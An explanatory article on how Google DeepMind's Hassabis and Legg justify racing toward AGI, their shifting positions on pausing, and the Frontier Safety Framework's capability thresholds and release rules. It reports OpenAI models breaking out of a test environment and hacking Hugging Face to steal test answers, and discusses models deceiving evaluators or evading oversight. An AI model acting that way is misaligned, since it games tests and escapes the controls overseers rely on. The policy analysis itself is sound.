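# Google DeepMind's leaders on racing, pausing and the Frontier Safety Framework

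## Why do Hassabis and Legg compete to build a technology they call dangerous?

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory and develops its Gemini models. It grew out of DeepMind, a London start-up that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. Hassabis had a background in chess, video games and neuroscience. Legg had studied theoretical computer science and written a doctoral thesis titled "Machine Super Intelligence". The two met at University College London in 2009, according to a 2023 TIME profile of Legg.

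Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million. Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg because he wanted Google's computing power, and in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) he says the founders knew they were "sort of underselling". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. Computing power was again a large part of the reason, since even Google did not have enough for two flagship projects at once.

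Hassabis was chief executive of the merged laboratory until August 2026, then became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations and the development of Gemini, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so Hassabis, who talks most about a slower path, no longer manages the models day to day. Legg has been chief AGI scientist since the merger. Hassabis, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika direct the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on what AGI may do to society. It opened in September 2026 with Legg as editor-in-chief, according to Сизов (2026), in *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ*.

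AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Legg came up with the phrase independently in 2002, five years after the physicist Mark Gubrud first used it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds them. Labs are in a race when each moves faster than it would if the others were not competing. A pause would stop frontier development for a time, and a slowdown would make it slower. A company can do either alone or by agreement with others.

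### What Legg has said

Legg keeps a low profile, and the record of his views is short. Around 2001, while working as a software engineer, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and became convinced that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this would give people a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use all of it, and that some time in the 2020s a model could train on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%.

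In 2011 Legg answered emailed questions for LessWrong, a blogging site where people were already arguing about the risks of AI. One question was how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg thought extinction would probably come eventually, with technology playing some part. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, his answer was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that somebody had built the AI badly, so the range is not his overall probability of doom. He also named AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

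In another answer, which has aged well, he wrote that awareness of the risk was too low but that raising awareness could backfire. By the time mainstream researchers were worried, he wrote, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

In May 2023, Legg and Hassabis both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not ask anyone to stop or slow AI development, so the leaders of a frontier lab could sign it without changing their plans.

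Legg was fairly hopeful that year about making powerful AI behave as its makers intend. He describes the problem as "doable", and he told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would have solved it by 2028. He also gave even odds of human-level AI by the same year. If the two were independent, even these hopeful estimates would imply a 15% chance of having the AI by 2028 without the solution. They surely aren't independent, and Legg hasn't made this calculation himself.

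Legg explained his reasons for hope more fully in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He doubted that anyone could contain a very capable system, so he thought it had to be ethical from the start. He wanted it to make hard decisions as a careful person does, by listing the options, using a good model of the world to predict what follows from each, and weighing the results against ethical principles before acting. He described a language model that simply produces its first answer as "blurting", and thought that training it to blurt better things was unlikely to be robust. People would have to check the system's reasoning as well as its behaviour.

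Patel objected that a system could understand every ethical code and still follow the wrong one, and that rewarding it for seeming ethical might teach it to deceive. Legg granted that instilling the right values is "the challenge" and that reinforcement has dangerous aspects. Speaking for himself rather than the company, he proposed specifying the principles, questioning the system at length and continuing to monitor how it reasons. This explains how to notice a failure but not how to prevent one.

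This approach helps explain why Legg would build a technology that worries him. He thinks a consistently ethical system also needs excellent reasoning and a deep understanding of the world, which makes safety "a capabilities thing to some extent". In 2011 he called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because without a concrete understanding of AGI, abstract work on making it safe would be "very shaky". If he is right, some safety work cannot be done until much of the capability exists.

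Patel also asked whether labs should set capability thresholds in advance, and pause or slow down if they reach one without certain protections in place. Legg said this was sensible but "quite hard to do". Google DeepMind published its own attempt, the Frontier Safety Framework, the following year.

In December 2025 Legg gave the mathematician Hannah Fry a more detailed forecast with two levels of AGI, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people perform. Full AGI covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years after it. To meet his test for minimal AGI, a system must first pass a broad set of ordinary human tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings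 must then search for months without finding a weak spot. Minimal AGI is close to what he called simply AGI in 2023, so his forecast has not changed.

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had both declared that AGI was here. Legg disagreed in a Financial Times interview, which 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) relays. He also said that capabilities were growing very fast and that the industry could not let them get ahead of safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested slowing the release of frontier models without halting development completely. Legg thought the idea worth considering, provided people worked out how to do it. That is the nearest he has come to endorsing a slowdown, and he appears to have taken no public position on a full pause.

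His approach to safety depends on people being able to read a model's reasoning. That same week, two Google DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, argued in one of the institute's first essays that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a worrying decline in how readable its reasoning is, and that competition may weaken a company's incentive to fix the problem.

### Hassabis's shrinking timeline and his slower plan

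Legg's predicted date for AGI has not changed, but Hassabis's has moved closer. For a long time Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. In May 2026 he still broadly expected it around 2030 but saw 2029 as possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. By October he was telling the Wall Street Journal that it was two to three years away, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026).

Hassabis also sets a high bar for AGI, which he thinks requires original thought. In February 2026 he proposed testing for this by giving an AI only the science known before 1901 and seeing whether it can produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity. That sounds much more like Legg's full AGI than his minimal kind. Counting from 2028, Legg's full AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2034, while Hassabis now expects something similar by about 2029.

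It also leaves little time for the plan he says he would have preferred. In a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis said that with a magic wand he would have built AGI in a research facility "perhaps like a CERN". The member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, share the cost of machines that none of them would easily build alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Hassabis wants to copy the shared effort and the lack of hurry, with the best minds criticising one another's ideas, testing rigorously and understanding each step before taking the next. This might delay AGI by ten years.

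Hassabis answers the obvious objection, that a ten-year delay would lead to deaths that AI could prevent, by arguing that patients would not have to wait for AGI. Researchers would turn parts of the general work into specialised tools along the way, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

The idea of a "CERN for AI" long predates the Stanford talk, and second-hand reports tend to confuse two versions of it. At Stanford, Hassabis described it as a path that had not been taken. In an earlier episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, he still favoured creating one for the final few years before AGI, for the sake of safety, according to a listener's notes posted as *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*. In early 2025 he paired it with two other bodies: an inspectorate like the International Atomic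 Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects, and a sort of technical United Nations to decide how the world uses the systems.

On Hassabis's October forecast, those final few years have begun. In 2026 he has proposed something much more modest, a US-led standards body to vet the models of companies that keep competing (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

Hassabis says chatbots displaced the plan. He had not expected transformers, the design behind today's language models, to work so well on language alone. But systems could learn language from the internet without acting in the world through robots or simulations. That made AI a product that companies could improve with engineering and money, and investment followed.

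This explanation is incomplete, because DeepMind helped start the race years before chatbots made it far faster and better funded. Hassabis told Fortune that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, fired the "starting gun" for the modern AI era, and that OpenAI's founders watched the match and "wanted a piece of that action". When his interviewer said that Elon Musk and Sam Altman had started OpenAI because they feared a monopoly after Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis did not dispute it and spoke of "butterfly effects".

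### The case for staying in

Hassabis complains about the race as sharply as most of its critics do. At Stanford he called it probably "the most ferocious competitive environment" there has ever been, with companies racing each other and countries doing the same. He described the situation as a prisoners' dilemma. Everyone would be better off if all the labs took care, but a lab that spends longer making a model safe falls behind one that just releases it. Each lab therefore has a reason to hurry whatever the others do.

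An agreement between countries could change those incentives, but Hassabis has been pessimistic about reaching one. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told Axios that rules had to be international and that the world seemed to find this very difficult. The United States and Britain refused to sign even the summit's loosely worded declaration. AFP's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025) quotes him saying that June that cooperation was "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". He would support a pause if everyone joined, but he does not expect that to happen.

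The reason Hassabis gives most often for competing is AI's benefit to science and medicine. DeepMind's original business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and he told the video journalist Cleo Abram, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, that improving human health was the best use of AI. He surely means it, since AlphaFold is free and, by his count, more than three million researchers use it. But as a reason for racing to AGI, it conflicts with his own CERN plan, in which specialised tools deliver the cures while AGI is delayed.

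Hassabis also has a commercial reason for competing, which he connects to medical research. He told Fortune that research like AlphaFold is expensive, and that Google can only give the results away if it also succeeds as a business. After ChatGPT, that meant keeping up with competitors. He is proud of having got "the shipping culture going" at Google, and he describes the contest between companies as close to life or death. The events of summer 2026 show why it might feel that way. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news that Hassabis was giving up the chief executive's job.

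Another reason to compete is influence. In Wired's *Demis Hassabis on the Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025), Hassabis said it could be very bad if people built the first AI systems unsafely or with the wrong values. If so, it matters who builds them. He wants Google to be a "role model", and he expects banks and health companies to reward whichever lab can offer guarantees about how its systems behave. Manyika says the only race Google wants to be in is the one to get the technology right.

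The problem with this argument is that every founder of a frontier lab can make it. Each careful newcomer brings talent, money and results, the others speed up in response, and the field ends up moving faster than if the careful people had stayed out. In 2023, Patel suggested to Legg that people who had entered the field to advance safety might, on net, have advanced capabilities far more. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, argues that risks of the size Legg acknowledges justify halting development.

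Legg conceded, "I think we have accelerated capabilities," then gave what is probably the best reply available. He said DeepMind was one group in a large field and had nothing to do with ImageNet, the image-recognition project that drew so much investment into AI. Good ideas are often "in the air", so a researcher about to publish may find that someone else has the same result. DeepMind had perhaps sped things up a bit, he argued, but most of the progress would have happened before long. He added that DeepMind had a safety team when hardly anyone else did. Its first safety hire, in about 2013, would only take the work part-time because he feared for his career, and Legg thinks the company's example gave the subject some credibility.

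The argument for staying in the race has grown stronger as the field has become more crowded, and DeepMind's early success is part of the reason for the crowding. In 2010, by Hassabis's account, nobody was talking about AI, and adding or removing one well-funded company could make a real difference to the pace. In 2026, with several rich labs close together, Google's withdrawal would probably delay AGI by less, and it would remove two leaders who at least say they want to go slower.

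The case for competing then depends mostly on influence, which has to show up in what Google does differently. There was little early evidence of that. Asked in 2023 how the company was making its first Gemini model behave, Legg told TIME that it was using much the same techniques as everyone else, and that more interesting ones might be needed a generation or two later. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years to start his own company. He said that working outside a public company gave his team room to make decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest.

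## Under what conditions would Google DeepMind's leaders slow down or pause?

Hassabis says he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, but he doesn't seem to have ever offered to slow Google DeepMind down unilaterally. In 2023 he thought a pause could make things worse, but by July 2026 he was proposing an organisation that could coordinate a slowdown.

### The 2023 pause letter

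In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed it. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei refused. Hassabis later explained his reasons to Sebastian Mallaby for the biography *The Infinity Machine*. He said that only the signatories would have stopped, whereas a pause needs the whole world, "including China", and he asked who would have monitored it. He also thought that chips and data centres would keep improving during a pause, so many more people could join the race when it ended.

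The letter wasn't binding, but it called for a verifiable pause by all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. There also weren't many labs to persuade. No rival had released a model as good as GPT-4, and Hassabis told Mallaby that he saw some hope in the fact that there were "only a few leading actors, and we all know each other". That sounds like a good reason to try a pause early, before the field got more crowded. If only minor players would have stopped, this was partly because the heads of three leading labs wouldn't sign.

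His question about monitoring was a better one. When he asked it in 2023, neither Britain nor the United States had a public institute for testing frontier models, and nobody had a monitoring scheme or treaty ready. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs wrote that the world still lacked the tools to pace AI development. The problem may be solvable, because frontier AI needs scarce chips and huge data centres, which governments can monitor, as EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* points out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and let people keep the AI applications they already have.

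The argument about chips is the weakest of the three. Hassabis asked Mallaby to imagine a ten-year moratorium, after which a programming prodigy in a garage owns a computer as powerful as a data centre, but the letter proposed only six months. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows by about 19% in six months, which would let in hardly any new competitors. After ten years a dollar buys 32 times as much, so a training run that once needed 25,000 chips would need about 780, and more efficient training methods would lower that number further. Many more organisations could then afford to compete, though a lone programmer probably still could not.

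So the worry is serious for a long pause but nearly irrelevant to a six-month one. It also applies to the CERN-style project that Hassabis says he would have preferred, which might have delayed AGI by ten years while chips kept improving. He could reply that scientists at such a project would spend the decade learning how to make AI safe, but people could also do that during a moratorium that allowed safety research.

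### From "I think so" to a standards body

Reports that Hassabis thinks current AI doesn't warrant a pause go back to his 2025 interview with Wired's Steven Levy. Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society* mentions the pause in its headline, but it quotes him making a narrower claim about the models of 2025: "I don't think today's systems are posing any sort of existential risk."

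In January 2026, Hassabis shared a stage with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he still put AGI five to ten years away. He said it might be good to have a "slightly slower pace" than that so that society could get things right, which would take some coordination. When an interviewer on another panel asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

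At the joint session, the chair, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, suggested that everyone should hope for AGI to take a little longer. Either Hassabis or Amodei replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." This was the strongest line of the session, but it isn't clear who said it. The World Economic Forum transcript attributes it to Hassabis, but speech-recognition software produced that transcript. Transformer attributes it to Amodei, who may be the likelier speaker because he had already said twice that he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline.

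Six months later, Hassabis was more concrete. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a US standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it.

The new body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power, and the AI industry would probably pay for most of it. The federal government would oversee the body. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on the board. Hassabis wants independents to hold a majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

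The body would choose a set of benchmarks and keep them up to date. Any model that scored above the body's thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether its developer published the weights or not. The developer would become a "Frontier Lab", and the body would encourage it to publish technical details of its models, vet key staff and put enough money into safety research. Smaller companies and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

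At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Hassabis wrote "up to", so a lab could submit its model three days before launch and still follow the plan, although *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives the period as at least 30 days. Testers would look for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Eventually they would write their own secret tests, so that labs couldn't tune their models to pass. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis set no date for this stage, though he told Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of 2026.

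Hassabis devoted half a sentence to a slowdown, writing that the scheme could become stricter if the situation was serious enough, up to and including "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would decide that it was necessary, what evidence they would need, or whether a lab could refuse. The tests happen when a lab has a finished model and wants to release it. To slow development, the body would also need to know about training runs in progress and the AI systems that labs use privately for their own research, but the plan gives it no routine way to find out.

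A month earlier, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a tougher system, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Testing would be compulsory for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could block or reverse a release if the model posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. A government agency could run the tests or authorise private organisations to do so, and the second option would be quite similar to Hassabis's standards body. The main difference is that Amodei wants the government to have the power from the start to block releases.

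A regulator could in principle step in before training starts if the threshold is based on computing power, because a lab knows in advance how much it will use, whereas nobody knows a model's benchmark scores until it exists. But a regulator who looks only at computing power will miss a dangerous model trained with little of it.

In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori objected to Amodei's essay, arguing that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide and that restricting deployment won't prevent a catastrophe. A lab could keep a model from the public indefinitely and still use it to build a more powerful one. The same objection applies to Hassabis, apart from the half-sentence about a slowdown.

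### "Pacing the Frontier" and the September exchange

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after Hassabis's essay, employees of the frontier labs published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this to mean controlling when developers in a country, or in the world, build AI above a given capability level.

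The AI workers weren't asking anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted to be able to pause later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

Google DeepMind's signatories included Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads its safety and alignment work. Legg was on the list by 30 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Hassabis appears not to have signed, since the press reports that name Amodei and other well-known signatories don't mention him. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, but the same reports mention no endorsement from Google.

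Support was also weaker among Google's staff. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 191 signatures from Google, 330 from OpenAI and 533 from Anthropic. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a slightly later count, equal to about 2% of staff at Google DeepMind and almost 10% at Anthropic. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

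Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement was far too soft. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it as much as experts disagree about AI. Zvi also wanted stronger wording, but thought a blunter statement would have lost many of the most important signatories. He is probably right, and that limits what anyone can infer from a signature like Legg's about when Legg would slow down.

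In September the debate turned to whether to slow down now. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just quit Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow their work. He proposed first placing independent safety reviewers inside the labs, then having companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards. Global agreements would follow, with strict limits on chip exports to anyone who stayed out.

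Altman and Musk quickly agreed. Hassabis wrote on X that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His brief post goes further than his answer at Davos. Amodei's plan starts with a few companies and works outwards, so supporting it means accepting that some will have to act before the whole world has joined. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to take the first step by 15 September, according to EconoTimes, which doesn't list Google.

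President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, and Nvidia was urging the industry to speed up at a San Francisco conference that week (Abril, 2026, *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia's urges acceleration*). An expert told CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. But in a New York State Assembly statement (2026), the legislators behind three US state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves immediately.

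Hassabis's latest statement, on 1 December, adds little. He reposted remarks on AI by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called regulation and governance "very important", according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). By then he was no longer chief executive, so a slowdown at Google was not his decision alone.

### Two labs and two games

Hassabis calls the race a prisoners' dilemma, but some of his remarks would fit an assurance game. The table uses invented numbers to show the difference. Two labs each choose whether to slow down or race, and each number is one lab's score for that outcome. Higher is better, and the other lab's scores follow the same pattern.

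| Game | This lab's choice | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game | Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Assurance game | Race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab scores one point more by racing than by slowing, whatever the other lab does. Both labs therefore race and score 1 each, although they would score 3 each if both slowed.

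The assurance game differs only in that racing ahead alone scores 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the lab's leaders fear that a rushed system would escape their control. A lab that is sure the other will slow down now prefers to slow down too, since that scores 3 rather than 2. It races only if it expects the other to race. With these numbers, it should slow down whenever it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

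It is harder for a lab to be confident that a slowdown will hold when every rival has to join. Suppose a lab has five rivals, any one of which can spoil the slowdown by racing, and it gives each an independent 85% chance of keeping its word. The chance that all five do is only 44%, so the lab will race, even though it would rather not and trusts each rival quite a lot.

Most of what Hassabis has said fits both games. He complains that a careful lab falls behind a careless one, and in both games a lab that slows down alone scores 0. His "I think so" at Davos also fits both, because in each game all the labs do better if they all slow down than if they all race. To find out which game he thinks he is in, someone would have to ask what Google would do if its rivals had definitely stopped and it could carry on undetected. He doesn't seem to have answered that in public. Amodei came closer to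 answering it at Davos. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" they could work it out, which is what someone who thought he was in an assurance game would say.

Verification would nearly solve an assurance game by itself. If inspectors could show each lab that the others had slowed, each would choose to slow as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same information wouldn't change the outcome, because a lab that knows its rival has slowed still does better by racing, which gives it 4 points. Inspection helps there only if cheating carries a penalty. With these numbers, the penalty has to average more than one point per cheat, so a penalty of 2 is enough if inspectors catch more than half the cheats. The penalty could be a fine, or the other lab could start racing again.

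The standards body would provide part of this. In Hassabis's plan, a lab whose model fails a test would lose access to the American market, which is a heavy penalty. But a lab that secretly kept racing through a slowdown might pass every test and avoid that penalty.

### What critics make of the offer

A promise to pause if everyone else does requires no sacrifice while nobody expects the others to pause. Transformer described the message from Davos as helplessness, and Minton Beddoes ended the session by telling the two men that they could do something about it. Hassabis can fairly reply that if Google stopped alone, its rivals would take the lead. He also spent months before July briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs on his plan.

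But this doesn't explain why his conditions are so vague. He could name the companies and countries whose agreement would be enough, the proof of compliance he would want, and how long Google would then stop for. Google wouldn't fall behind by stating these terms, because it wouldn't have to stop until the others had accepted them.

Other critics worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* notes that the big labs already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models addresses much of this concern.

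FINRA's history suggests that the greater danger is leniency towards the companies that provide the funding. Kahn cites a consultancy's finding that FINRA labelled no firms as high-risk in the first year it had the power to, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. Secret tests and a board with an independent majority would help. Bengio accepts the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary rules, but he wants independent audits of compliance and a precise timetable for making the rules compulsory. Kahn also points out that the scheme wouldn't cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

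The most cynical reading is that a slowdown suits the labs. According to EconoTimes, it would give overstretched companies time to earn back what they have spent, delay stricter laws and keep smaller competitors from catching up. It could also give them an excuse if their models stopped improving. The timing of Hassabis's essay also looks convenient for Google, since Gemini 3.5 Pro was running late that July and a company that is behind gains most when everyone slows down. But he had also asked for a slower pace in January, when Minton Beddoes was describing OpenAI as the company in trouble and he was telling the Davos audience that Google was back near the top of the leaderboards.

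## What does the Frontier Safety Framework require, and could it stop a model?

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out how the company looks for dangerous abilities in its most capable models and how it responds when it finds them. In principle, these rules could slow the company down whatever its rivals do. Under the current version, Google's own reviewers can block a model's public release. Very little in the framework would stop Google from developing that model further, and the current version no longer has the first version's clause about putting development on hold.

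METR, a research non-profit, introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023 and later, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve developers that had one. Google DeepMind was the third frontier lab to publish one, in May 2024. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026 and published without a press release, appears to be the latest. It was at the top of Google DeepMind's own list of versions in late July, and in September *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) still covered its changes as news.

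### The thresholds

The Framework is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce it. Google sets them by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. The table summarises the thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and ML R&D for machine learning research and development.

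| Domain | Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | TCL | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | None given |
| CBRN | CCL | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | CCL | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
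| Harmful manipulation | CCL (exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result | 2+ |
| ML R&D and misalignment | TCL (stealth and situational awareness) | Understand its own situation and get round basic oversight, so that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | None given |
| ML R&D and misalignment | CCL (acceleration) | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates, and it has already done so | 3 |
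| ML R&D and misalignment | CCL (automation) | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1% to 2%, it would add 100 expected deaths a year. The two CBRN thresholds differ mainly in whether the expected harm is significant or severe, and Google gives no figure for where one ends and the other begins. This makes it hard for an outsider to check which threshold a model has reached.

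The security levels describe how well a model's weights are protected against theft or tampering. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief can use them to run a copy of the model and remove its safeguards. RAND, an American research organisation, devised the scale, which runs from 1 to 5. Google added level 2+, which is level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state. It might include background checks, searches for intruders, and staff on call around the clock. Level 3 adds measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 also isolates the weights and tightens data-centre security.

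Google accepts that states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but it recommends only security level 2+ for such a model. It argues that defenders can automate too and that stricter security would reduce innovation too much.

A model reaches the acceleration CCL only after people have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially, so some of the danger is already present by then. The equivalent threshold in version 1.0 was a model that *could* significantly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. That threshold was easier to measure and gave earlier warning.

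### One model's route to release

Before Google first releases a frontier model outside the company, it has to carry out a critical capability assessment. This relies mainly on early warning evaluations, which test for the particular dangerous abilities Google has identified, such as hacking. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that real users would give it, because a model tested without them can look safer than it is.

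Each CCL has an alert threshold set a little below it. Google can base this threshold on test scores, expert opinion or other information. In a hypothetical case, the cyber threshold is solving six out of ten difficult hacking challenges, and the new model solves seven. The model hasn't necessarily reached the CCL, but it or a successor might before the next full assessment.

Google then studies how close the model is to the CCL, bringing in outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. If it decides that the risk is still acceptable and the CCL is still far off, the plan may simply be to raise the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, since a test may turn out to be too easy, but it also means that Google can raise a threshold its own model has just reached.

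If the model has instead reached the cyber CCL, Google needs two kinds of mitigation. Security mitigations protect the weights, and the recommended level for this CCL is 2+. Deployment mitigations make the model harder to misuse. They could include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts, checking users' identities and paying outsiders who find ways round the safeguards.

Google then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place. Testers attack the safeguards, and analysts consider how many people will have access, how often criminals have tried similar things, and how much more capable the model may become after release. Because this model has reached a CCL, Google also writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of severe harm is acceptably low. A model that had reached only a TCL would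 not need one.

What Google calls the "appropriate governance function" must then judge the remaining risk acceptable before the release can go ahead. If incidents after release undermine the safety case, Google may revise it and send the changes back for review. The one shortcut is for small releases to trusted testers, where the governance function can waive the capability assessment if it judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL.

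### What the rules can stop

Whether a missing mitigation blocks anything depends on what Google wants to do with the model next.

| Threshold reached | Further development | High-risk internal use | External release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber or manipulation | Adequate security | Adequate security | Adequate security and deployment mitigations |
| ML R&D CCL | Adequate security | Adequate security and deployment mitigations | Adequate security and deployment mitigations |
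| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Adequate security | Adequate security and deployment mitigations* | Adequate security and deployment mitigations* |

*Google can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous.

High-risk internal use means, for example, letting a model automate AI research or build the company's security systems. Google has good reason to include it, because a misaligned model can do damage even if the public never uses it. For the misuse domains, Google thinks background checks and access restrictions already deal with the danger from its own staff.

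Security is the only condition the framework places on further development. In theory, work on a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) would have to wait if its weights were badly protected. But Google doesn't have to meet the recommended security level if it can "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, so it can decide for itself that development may continue.

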